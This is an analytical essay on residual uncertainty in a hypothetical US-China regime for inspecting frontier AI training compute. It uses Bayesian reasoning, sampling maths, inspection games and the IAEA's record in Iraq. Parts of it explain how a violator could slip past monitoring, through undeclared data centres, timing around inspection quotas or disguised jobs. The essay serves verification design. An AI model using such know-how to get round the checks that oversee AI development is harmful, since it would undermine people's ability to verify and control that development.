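# How Much Uncertainty Remains When an AI Compliance Regime Appears to Work

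## What does it mean for an AI compliance regime to appear to be working?

An AI compliance regime is a set of rules on artificial intelligence (AI), together with the declarations, inspections, monitoring and penalties meant to make parties follow them. The parties may be companies under a national law or states under an international agreement. If inspectors find no serious violation over several years, the regime has a clean record for that period, but its members may still doubt whether everyone has followed the rules. Residual uncertainty is the doubt that remains after they have weighed all the evidence the regime produces.

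The reference case here is an agreement between two rival states about training, the stage at which developers build an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over data. Each state must declare any training run that uses more than a fixed total amount of computation, called the compute threshold, and must open the data centres that host such runs to the other's inspectors. A data centre that its owner has reported and opened to checks is a declared site, and an unreported one is an undeclared site. Inspectors have visited the declared sites for three years and found nothing wrong. The meters, logs and staff interviews have matched the declarations. Both states may have complied, but a covert programme, meaning a deliberate and hidden effort to do what the rules forbid, could have left the same inspection reports if its organisers hid it well enough.

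### Why the rules attach to large training runs

An agreement between rivals has to cover something outsiders can observe. Ideas and code are hard to observe because they fit on a laptop and can cross borders unseen. Large-scale training is easier to observe because it needs many specialised chips, buildings to hold them, and enough electricity to run and cool them for months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore consider only activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They reason that rules at this scale apply to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, without affecting smaller users.

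The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision common in training. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, ten thousand chips running for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 7 megawatts. Somebody has to buy the chips, connect the power and employ people to run the site, and each of these steps leaves traces.

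However, the threshold counts total computation, so a developer can reach it with fewer chips by running them for longer. One thousand H100s would reach the same total in 1,000 days, a little under three years, on a tenth of the power. Few developers would work so slowly, given how quickly the field moves, but a state with a strong motive might, and in the reference case three years would be just long enough.

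### Monitoring, verification and compliance

Monitoring means collecting data about what a party does, such as power readings, chip logs, satellite images and engineers' answers in interviews. Verification means judging what those data show, which inspectors do by comparing them with the rules and the party's declarations. Compliance means actually keeping the rules, and outsiders can only infer it. When a government announces that another state complies, it is making a political decision based on verification and other considerations.

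Suppose a power meter at a declared site records 6 per cent more electricity over a month than the declared training run should have needed. Taking that reading is monitoring. Verification is the next step, in which engineers try to work out whether a hot summer, inefficient code or a second, undeclared job explains the difference. They may not find an answer, because the comparison depends on estimating how much power a given workload should draw on a given set of chips, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. The inspecting government must then decide whether to raise the matter, ask for another visit or let it go. It will also have to weigh other concerns, such as a trade negotiation or an intelligence source that an accusation might expose, and if it lets the matter go, the record will show no violation.

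The phrase "no serious violation found" reflects what officials chose to treat as serious as well as what inspectors saw. Refusals of access are one example. Baker and colleagues observe that a verification procedure may never catch the forbidden act itself, because a violator can stop cooperating. They suggest that an agreement could define such refusal as a procedural violation, and that the other parties could presume a substantive violation behind it, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A reader of the three-year record in the reference case would want to know whether it includes delayed or refused visits that someone filed as minor.

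The word "working" is also ambiguous. In the ordinary sense, a regime works if it is the reason for the parties' restraint. But a state may stay below the threshold because it fears discovery, because it has no current use for a larger run, or because it cannot get the chips. The inspection reports would look the same in all three cases. If only a chip shortage holds a state back, however, its clean record is a poor guide to what it will do once its supply improves.

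Complying with a rule also doesn't guarantee that the rule achieves its purpose. Baker and colleagues note that even robust proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than a stated number of operations would not settle whether that limit addresses the danger that worried governments. That question needs a separate analysis. Residual uncertainty, as defined above, concerns only compliance, so a regime could in principle reduce it almost to nothing while enforcing a badly chosen threshold.

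### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that the rules require. Correctness and completeness require different evidence, and inspectors can usually establish correctness much more easily.

Suppose one of the two states has declared nine sites and twenty training runs. Inspectors can test the declaration's correctness by visiting the nine sites and checking the twenty runs. To establish its completeness, they would need grounds for believing there was no twenty-first run, which is difficult because the state under inspection drew up the list of sites they choose from. A missing run might have taken place at one of the nine sites, between the declared work, or at an undeclared tenth site.

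Baker and colleagues distinguish these possibilities in their framework, which divides the task into four goals, two for declared uses of computing power and two for undeclared ones. In the table below, a cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on one job.

| What inspectors must verify | The question in the reference case | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are reported accurately | Did the declared run, with the stated data and code, really produce this model? | Chip logs; data traffic between chips; a partial repeat of the run |
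| Declared uses have the required properties | Did the run keep to the agreed limits, and did the model pass any tests the agreement requires? | Tests on the declared model, data and code |
| Declared clusters have no hidden uses | Does the declared work account for all the computation done at the site? | Power meters and other sensors, compared with the declared work |
| No hidden clusters exist | Does anyone have another data centre, or a large scattered stock of chips, that could carry out a forbidden run? | Whistleblowers; interviews; national intelligence; satellite images |

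A clean record can rest on strong evidence for accurate reporting, required properties and full accounting at declared clusters, but on weak evidence about hidden clusters, because the instruments are at the declared sites. Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers of verification. Security features inside the chips could log traces of their activity. Network taps that both sides had examined beforehand could intercept the data passing between chips and reveal discrepancies with the declared work. Analog sensors such as power meters could help inspectors estimate the total computation at a site and check whether the declared jobs add up to it. If such equipment covered every chip at the nine declared sites and resisted tampering, the other government would learn a great deal about those sites from three years without a discrepancy.

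That government would learn much less from it about a tenth one. A power meter in one building records nothing about a building in another province. Baker and colleagues assign each layer its own mechanism for each of the four goals, hidden clusters included, and argue that any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance alone. They may be right. But if nobody has told the inspectors that a cluster exists, detection is likely to depend heavily on employees who report wrongdoing, staff who give inconsistent answers in interviews, and intelligence agencies. The working paper treats these personnel-based layers as the closest to ready, since they need little new technology, but rates the effectiveness of all of them as unclear. The effectiveness of a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices a covert programme needs and how loyal they are, and that of interviews depends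 on how well the accomplices lie. The paper includes satellite images and open-source information only as less robust supplements.

Two regimes with identical records may deserve different degrees of trust. In one, the two states might have traced nearly all advanced chips from the factory to the data centre and given employees a protected way to report violations, while in the other, inspectors visited only declared sites. Both could report three years without a serious violation, but a government in the second regime would have more reason to worry. A fourth year of visits to the same sites would do little to help, because the evidence about those sites is already good. How much more reason it has to worry depends on how likely each regime was to find a hidden cluster if there had been one, and on how much computing power a state could hide.

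Good evidence at declared sites is not guaranteed either. Nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies involved, and Baker and colleagues expect that violators could circumvent the chip-based layers and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. Some existing chips may prove too insecure to monitor from within and may need replacing. A state may also distrust the companies that supply the monitoring hardware, particularly if they come from the rival state. The working paper does outline a plausible answer to every implementation problem it identifies, drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews. This is encouraging as a research agenda but weaker as a prediction of performance, because a plausible outline still has to be built and tested, and a determined state would look for problems the paper missed.

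### Agreements and laws in late 2026

No inspection regime for frontier AI is operating between states, so any claim about how well one would detect cheating, or how much evidence of compliance a clean record would provide, is a forecast.

The reference case most closely resembles the United States and China, which so far have agreed to talk. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a bilateral dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Trump ruled out a slowdown. He said that the country in the lead does not "open it up" to its rival, according to CBS News' *Trump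 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was speaking about sharing technology, not inspections, but a government with that attitude seems unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres.

The incident channel relies on self-reporting, so a clean record is hard to interpret. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Until they do, a year without notifications could mean that nothing happened, that a company kept an incident from its own government, or that a government knew of an incident and decided not to report it to the other.

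The talks continued in November with modest aims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said beforehand that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and the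 two have yet to settle which operations count as major. Because nobody is inspecting, a lack of reported violations would not be useful evidence of compliance.

聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group, said both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next round. It is unknown whether the round took place or what it produced. Expectations were low. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

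Domestic rules go further in some respects. In China, regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, but the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, has proposed such a role, which Zhao stressed is not part of current US regulation. The United States has a voluntary White House accord with AI companies, the European Union has powers to enforce its own AI law, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. These arrangements may eventually provide evidence of how well audits and self-reports reveal problems, but they do not give a rival government a way to check for itself.

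The Safe AI Forum paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how the United States and China could turn broad aims into concrete claims that each can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and Shih and colleagues expect that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take further research and testing, as well as engagement with public authorities and industry.

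## How much does a clean inspection record prove?

A state that complies will normally have a clean record, but so will a state that cheats without being caught. How much a clean record proves therefore depends on how likely inspectors were to detect cheating. Three years without a finding are good evidence that there was no covert programme if inspections would almost certainly have exposed one in that time, but they prove little if inspectors would probably have missed it.

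Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns this comparison into a number. The reference case uses invented figures, not estimates, to show the reasoning.

### Three clean years, worked through

The calculation needs a prior probability, which is how likely a government thinks a violation is before it considers the new evidence, and a detection probability, which is the chance that the regime finds an existing violation within a stated time. Suppose the inspecting government begins with a 10 per cent prior that its rival is running a covert programme, and that the regime would have a 60 per cent chance of finding such a programme in any one year.

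Of 1,000 rivals in this position, 100 would run covert programmes and 900 would not. Over the first year, inspectors would find 60 of the 100 and miss 40. If we ignore false alarms, which are warning signs from a party that is complying, the 900 compliant states would all have clean records too. That makes 940 clean records, of which 40, or about 4.3 per cent, belong to cheats.

The general formula follows the same steps. Write π for the prior and q for the yearly detection probability. The probability that a state cheats and still has a clean year is π(1 − q), and the probability that it complies is 1 − π. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

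P(cheating | clean year) = π(1 − q) / [π(1 − q) + (1 − π)].

If each year brings an independent chance of detection, (1 − q) becomes (1 − q)<sup>n</sup> after n clean years. The probability is then about 1.7 per cent after two clean years and about 0.7 per cent after three.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The government starts at odds of 1 to 9 that its rival is cheating, and each clean year multiplies those odds by 0.4. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if a party is cheating divided by its probability if the party is complying. Over three years the ratio falls to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so a compliant state is about sixteen times as likely as a cheating one to have a clean record. False alarms would weaken this evidence slightly, because fewer compliant states would have clean records. If 5 per cent of compliant states produced a false alarm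 each year, the chance of cheating after three clean years would be 0.8 per cent instead of 0.7.

The assumption that years are independent is much more serious. A covert programme that escapes notice in its first year usually does so for a reason, such as a convincing cover story or a small and loyal staff, and that reason will probably still hold in the second year.

### What a blind spot does to the calculation

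The extreme case is a blind spot, a kind of violation that the regime cannot see however often it inspects. A regime with instruments only at declared sites, and no informants or intelligence about anywhere else, cannot see violations at any undeclared site. Suppose that 30 per cent of possible covert programmes, weighted by how likely the rival is to choose each kind, fall into a blind spot, and that the regime still detects 60 per cent of all programmes in the first year. It must then catch six in seven of the programmes it can see each year.

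Of the hundred cheating states in the thousand, 30 now have invisible programmes and 70 have visible ones. Inspectors find 60 of the visible programmes in the first year, which leaves 40 cheating states among the 940 with clean records, the same 4.3 per cent as before. Only one or two visible programmes remain undetected after the second year and almost none after the third, but all 30 invisible programmes remain.

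| Clean years | Probability of a covert programme, no blind spot | Probability of a covert programme, 30% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 3.2% |

If b is the share of covert programmes in the blind spot, the probability can never fall below πb / (πb + 1 − π), which here is 3.2 per cent. After the third clean year, it is already within a few hundredths of a percentage point of that floor. Seven more years of visits would add expense and friction but barely lower the probability.

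A clean year changes the mix of programmes that could still exist. Three-quarters of those that survive the first year are in the blind spot, so the chance of catching a surviving programme drops from 60 per cent in the first year to 21 per cent in the second and 4 per cent in the third, although the inspectors work exactly as before. A government that kept assuming 60 per cent would put the remaining doubt at 0.7 per cent, less than a quarter of the correct figure. It could not discover this mistake from the inspection reports, because both regimes produce the same clean years. To learn which regime it has, the government must study how a covert programme could be hidden, for example by asking its own experts to plan one.

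This is why the floor matters more than the number of inspections. If the government doubled its effort, so that visible programmes faced two rounds a year and 98 per cent of them were detected, three clean years would still leave 3.2 per cent. If it instead spent the money on a new source of evidence that halved the blind spot, perhaps by tracing chips from the factory, the floor would fall to 1.6 per cent.

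No programme is completely hidden, since an engineer may defect or a supplier may talk, but a small chance of exposure changes little on the timescale that matters to a government. If programmes in the blind spot had a 2 per cent chance of being exposed each year, the probability that one exists would still be 3.1 per cent after three clean years and 2.7 per cent after ten.

### The size of the violation and the age of the evidence

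Epidemiologists make this kind of calculation to show that a country is free of a disease. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) examines what several years without a detected case proved about polio in Australia. Most polio infections cause no symptoms, so health services look for children with sudden limp paralysis and test their stools for the virus. The laboratory test finds the virus about 97 per cent of the time. But an infection gets tested only if it causes paralysis (which happens in roughly 0.1 to 2 per cent of infections), a doctor reports the case, and someone collects adequate samples in time.

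Watkins and colleagues multiplied the probabilities along this chain. If one person in 100,000 were infected, about 200 people nationally, surveillance would have an 8.2 per cent chance of detecting the infection each month. If one in a million were infected, about 20 people, the chance would be only 0.9 per cent. They started from an even chance that the country was free of the virus. Five years without a detection raised that chance to 96.9 per cent assuming an outbreak of about 200 people, but only to 56.5 per cent assuming one of about 20.

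A detection probability therefore means little without a stated violation size. Three clean years might nearly rule out a hidden cluster of ten thousand chips but provide almost no evidence against one of a thousand. The polio figures also show that an excellent final check can do little when earlier steps are weak. An inspector who could immediately recognise a forbidden training run would still need someone to identify the building where it was happening.

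Watkins and colleagues also discounted older evidence, because a traveller could have brought the virus in since the last clean month. Without the discount, their monthly detection figures would give a probability of freedom of roughly 99 per cent for the larger outbreak and 63 per cent for the smaller. Older inspections of a state also count for less, because it may comply for two years and then start a covert programme. Suppose that in the running example, without the blind spot, a state that has complied so far has a 2 per cent chance of starting one at the beginning of each later year. The probability of a covert programme after three clean years is then 1.9 per cent instead of 0.7, and it settles near 1.4 per cent as the record grows. Better inspections can lower this limit by catching new programmes sooner, but more inspections of the same kind cannot lower the limit set by a blind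 spot.

### How many sites do inspectors need to visit?

So far the 60 per cent has stood for everything the regime does. For one part of it, random visits to declared sites, the detection probability can be derived directly. Let N be the number of declared sites, d the number at which a violation is under way, and n the number that inspectors choose at random, without visiting any site twice. There are C(N, n) possible selections, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. Of these, C(N − d, n) avoid every violating site. The probability of including at least one is

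1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n).

A regime larger than the one in the reference case might have 200 declared sites, 2 of them violating. If inspectors visit 40 sites, a fifth of the total, the chance that both violating sites are among the 160 they skip is (160/200) × (159/199), or 64 per cent. They therefore have a 36 per cent chance of visiting at least one violating site. To raise that to 90 per cent, they would have to visit 137 sites, more than two-thirds of the total.

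How much a clean record proves depends heavily on the number of violating sites. If there were ten, 40 visits would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. If there were only one, the chance would be 20 per cent, and inspectors would need 180 visits to raise it to 90 per cent. A cheat therefore has reason to concentrate forbidden work in as few sites as capacity allows.

Nuclear inspectors set d according to the harm they want to prevent. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its sample sizes on the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a state would need for one bomb. The agency approximates the sample size as N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>), where β is the chance of a miss that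 it will accept. With 200 sites, 2 violations and a β of 10 per cent, this also gives 137. The paper found that an exact calculation never saves more than three inspections in the cases that matter for nuclear safeguards. An AI agreement could similarly define d as the smallest number of sites at which a state could carry out a forbidden run.

All of this assumes that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they visit the right site. Suppose they do so only half the time, because the operators have disguised the forbidden job as something routine. The probability of detecting a violation then falls from 36 to 19 per cent for 40 visits, and from 90 to 57 per cent for 137 visits. Even visiting all 200 sites would give only a 75 per cent probability, so no sampling plan with one visit per site could meet the 90 per cent goal. The formula also covers only the N sites on the list, so increasing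 n cannot bring an undeclared site into the sample.

### The rule of three

The sampling formula starts from an assumed number of violations. Governments often want to do the reverse and estimate, from a run of clean inspections, how many violations could still exist. The usual shortcut is the rule of three: if n random trials produce no findings, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of findings is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for estimating the risk of a complication that none of their patients had yet had, provided there were more than 30 patients.

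The rule comes from asking how high the true rate, p, could be before a run of n clean trials would become surprising. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 40 clean visits the bound is 7.5 per cent, or 15 of the 200 sites. The exact figure is 12, since inspectors do not visit any site twice. An announcement of "40 inspections, no violations" is therefore compatible with violations at 12 sites. Guidance on plant health from NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, likewise warns inspectors that "sampling can never prove that a pest is truly absent."

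The rule needs independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, sets out. Inspection records can break these conditions in several ways:

- Forty visits to the same five convenient sites are not forty independent trials.
- Three clean years are too few to count as trials. The shortcut would give a bound of 100 per cent, and the exact calculation gives 63 per cent.
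- The bound applies to the rate at which inspections find violations, not the rate at which violations occur. If inspectors recognise only half of the violations in front of them, the bound on violating sites doubles. For violations in a blind spot there is no bound at all.
- The probability does not stay constant if a state can see inspectors coming and stop in time.

Even where the conditions hold, the bound is a poor substitute for a probability. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent on the risk, but the old agent's known risk was 0.15 per cent, and nobody had reason to think the new one was twelve times as risky. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the probability that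 the next patient would react was 0.022 per cent.

A bound that looks cautious can also understate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8 per cent probability that she had the disorder. Using the expected rate, based on expert advice as well as the screening record, gave 5.3 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism, so the result no longer has the original 5 per cent margin.

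Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be candid about everything they know instead of building caution into each input. That is good advice for compliance too, but it is harder to follow because no earlier AI agreement can supply a starting figure, as doctors' long experience with the old contrast agent could. Parties to an AI agreement may also have reason to hide violations, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a contrast agent for side effects.

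### When the violator chooses

Suppose inspectors visit 40 of the 200 sites each year for three years, and the same two sites are in violation throughout. If the inspectors draw a fresh random sample every year, they have a 74 per cent chance of visiting a violating site at least once. If they never return to a site they have already visited, the chance rises to 84 per cent. But the inspected state could then move its forbidden work to a site that had already been visited, knowing that inspectors would not return.

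Research on inspection games, which began in the early 1960s, treats this problem as a contest between an inspector and an inspected party. In the RAND study *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) warned that a party might lower the chance of detection by tampering with the population from which inspectors draw their sample. In his game, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The inspected party can count the inspections and chooses when to commit a violation.

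A small version of the problem has two months and one inspection. The state gains 1 if it cheats unseen and loses 1 if it is caught. If the inspector always visits in the same month, the state can safely cheat in the other. The inspector therefore does best by choosing at random, with a one-third chance of visiting in the first month and a two-thirds chance of visiting in the second. The state then gains one-third on average whether it cheats at once or waits and cheats only if the inspection has already been used. But if the inspector visits in the first month and finds nothing, the state knows that no inspections remain and is certain to cheat in the second month, when it can't be caught.

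von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended Dresher's model to any number of intended violations with different rewards. He also studied what happens when the inspector commits in advance to a random schedule, using something like a roulette wheel that the other side can check. The inspected party then complies as long as any inspections remain and violates once they have run out. The record is spotless up to the last inspection, and it gives no warning of what follows.

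An AI agreement with a fixed yearly quota of visits could run into this problem. If inspectors used their last visit in October, the state would have two months without inspections. A forbidden run lasting 100 days wouldn't fit into that gap, but shorter violations would. The treaty could instead fix the overall frequency of inspections and let a public random device choose the dates, a variation that von Stengel suggests for future study. The state would then never know whether a visit was the last of the year.

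Ticket inspections on Munich's public transport show the same bias. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes a complaint by the city treasurer that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In a simple game between inspectors and passengers, fines should just cover the cost of the checks. Avenhaus attributes the shortfall partly to habitual fare dodgers, who recognised the inspectors before they could start checking. The passengers the inspectors checked were therefore more honest than passengers in general, and the share with valid tickets would have overstated the share of all passengers who paid. Past inspections of a state that can predict them overstate its compliance in the same way.

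### Fear of detection

The same strategic behaviour also gives a government a reason for confidence, because a state that expects detection may decide not to cheat at all. Avenhaus gives the condition. Let G be what a state gains from undetected cheating, L what it loses if it is caught, and β the probability that the regime misses the violation. The state does better to comply if

β < 1 / (1 + G/L).

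With a 60 per cent detection probability, β is 0.4, and the condition holds as long as the gain is less than one and a half times the loss. If the covert programme had to run for three years before it paid off, the regime without a blind spot would miss it only 6.4 per cent of the time, and cheating would make sense only if the gain were almost fifteen times the loss. A government that judges its rival's gain to be well below that level should start with a lower prior probability of cheating. False alarms weaken deterrence because they make compliance less attractive, so the regime needs a higher detection probability to deter the same state.

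Cryptographers use a similar idea when designing shared computations. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell define a covert adversary as a party that will cheat if it can but does not want to be caught. They consider this realistic in many business, political and diplomatic settings. A protocol against such a party only has to ensure that any attempt to cheat is detected with at least a stated probability, which they call the deterrence factor.

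In their basic protocol, one party prepares two encrypted versions of a calculation, and the other opens one at random to check it, then uses the other version. A party that has corrupted one version has an even chance of being caught. With ten versions the chance rises to nine in ten, but the protocol becomes moderately less efficient. Random checks of a data centre's logs could deter cheating in much the same way if the operator had to commit to all the logs before learning which ones inspectors would open.

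Aumann and Lindell note that their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating, and that a party may weigh the risk against the benefit. The deterrent also depends on being able to prove who cheated. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that the honest party receives a certificate it can publish as proof, and argues that even a small chance of detection would then deter cheating, because parties fear public exposure. Compliance monitoring may not produce such clear proof. A hardware fault may also cause a mismatch between a log and its declaration, so a state that expects to blame a mismatch on a malfunction has less to fear from detection.

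Deterrence also works mainly against the covert programmes that inspectors could have found, because a state that knows of a blind spot can use it without risk. In the earlier example, the 10 per cent prior has 7 points for visible programmes and 3 for invisible ones. If fear of detection removes 6 of the 7, the prior falls to 4 per cent. But three-quarters of that remainder is in the blind spot, so three clean years lower the figure only to 3.0 per cent, hardly below the 3.2 per cent that the same record leaves without deterrence.

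### Are the priors arbitrary?

Critics can fairly question the 10 per cent starting figure, because two officials with the same intelligence reports might honestly start at 1 per cent and 30 per cent. Rerunning the example with their figures shows how much the choice matters.

| Prior | One clean year | Three clean years | Three clean years, 30% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.06% | 0.3% |
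| 10% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 14.6% | 2.7% | 11.5% |

Without a blind spot, clean inspections narrow the gap between the two officials' estimates from 29 percentage points to less than 3. If their government would accept a 1 per cent probability of a covert programme, the more trusting official would be satisfied from the start and the sceptic after five clean years. With the blind spot, they are still 11 points apart after three years, and no number of clean years will bring the sceptic's estimate below 11.4 per cent.

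Starting from ignorance to avoid choosing a prior does not help much. If an event has not happened in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next. After three clean years, the rule would put the chance of a violation coming to light in the fourth at 20 per cent, whatever anyone knew about the state or the regime. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) shows how strong the hidden assumption is. Applied at the birth of AI research in 1956, the rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, within the first year. Winkler and colleagues found that supposedly neutral priors also give different results when nothing has happened yet. After 20 clean trials, the 95 per cent bound on the rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 13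 per cent, depending on which neutral prior the analyst picked.

The objection therefore holds for the final percentage, because no government can calculate it without a judgement about its rival. It doesn't apply to the likelihood ratio. Both officials can agree that three clean years cut the odds of cheating about sixteenfold if there is no blind spot, and only about threefold if there is one. They can also look for a better starting estimate by checking how often states under earlier inspection regimes turned out to be cheating despite a clean record.

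## How often have clean inspection records been wrong?

Outsiders can verify an inspection record only if an event such as a lost war, a defection or a change of government later opens the inspected state's files, as happened in Iraq and Syria. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq reported nothing amiss while the state was trying to build a nuclear bomb. In 2003, inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction there, and Iraq did not in fact have stockpiles, but the governments that went to war did not believe them. In Syria, inspectors oversaw the destruction of the chemical weapons the state had declared, but correctly suspected that it had not declared them all.

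### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and IAEA inspectors came twice a year to check its nuclear material. It had declared two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, all at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. These four facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the 1991 Gulf War, recalled in an interview for PNNL, an American national laboratory, that earlier inspectors had gone to only two or three facilities there, under heavy escort.

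The last clean finding came on 27 November 1990, nearly four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The IAEA announced that its inspectors could account for all the material under safeguards, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. As far as anyone knows, this was true. Dillon and Baute, who led the post-war inspections one after the other, write in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* (2001) that the first team to return after the war found the reactors' highly enriched uranium fuel apparently intact.

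But Iraq had spent about a decade and more than three billion dollars working on a bomb. It had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, and it was building two undeclared plants to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets. Dillon and Baute estimate that the plants together would have produced about 20 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium a year, enough for one bomb.

Iraq had also cheated on a small scale at a site the inspectors did visit. It made fuel in secret, irradiated it in a declared reactor and extracted plutonium, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). It got about six grams, less than a thousandth of what the agency assumes a bomb needs.

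Iraq also came close to a larger violation. After invading Kuwait, it began a crash programme to turn the safeguarded reactor fuel into a single bomb. A 1995 IAEA document gives April 1991 as the target for extracting the uranium and converting it to metal. Allied air raids stopped the work in January. Iraq was planning to misuse this fuel at about the time inspectors confirmed that none of it was missing. Inspectors visited every six months, so without the raids Iraq might have had the metal before they returned.

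Routine inspections revealed none of this. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors sweeping rights of access, but the first team, in May 1991, found only stripped buildings and burned records. The team did notice that Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, had a far larger electricity supply than that work would need. (An unusually large electricity supply could also reveal a hidden data centre.) Soon afterwards, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha, and veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya.

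In June 1991, guards refused to let a second team into a military camp. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July, and the IAEA's board found it in violation on 18 July. The crash programme stayed hidden until August 1995, more than four years after inspectors were given extraordinary powers. It came to light when Hussein Kamel, the general who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and the Iraqi government hurried to disclose what he might reveal.

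### How Iraq led to the Additional Protocol

Dillon and Baute accept that Iraq was a serious failure of the safeguards system, but they blame the system's design, not the inspectors. The inspectors' job was to check declared material at declared sites, and they did it. The undeclared plants were in what the last section called a blind spot, so more visits to the two reactors would not have found them. Dillon and Baute add that press reports from the late 1980s should have aroused suspicion, and that intelligence agencies presumably knew more. But nobody passed this information to the people who could have used it.

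Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA introduced on 15 May 1997, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted*. A state that accepts it must also declare related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges, and must usually admit inspectors to the sites of those activities at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country to look for the microscopic traces that nuclear work leaves. A state may say it cannot provide access to a location, but it must then try to satisfy the agency another way, for example at a neighbouring site.

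Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, argues that if inspectors had had such powers, Iraq could not have hidden most of its work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is plausible for Tuwaitha, which inspectors were already visiting, but less so for Tarmiya, 60 kilometres north of Baghdad, where they would first have needed a reason to go. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the most detailed review of this record with AI in mind, concludes that the agency has no comprehensive process of its own for finding undeclared facilities. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors a right to follow up tips from national intelligence agencies, but the tips themselves appear to be irreplaceable.

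Searching for undeclared activity also takes longer than checking a declared store. For 2021, the agency had not yet concluded whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement in force had undeclared material or activities. An AI agreement that let inspectors into only declared data centres would repeat the arrangement that failed in Iraq.

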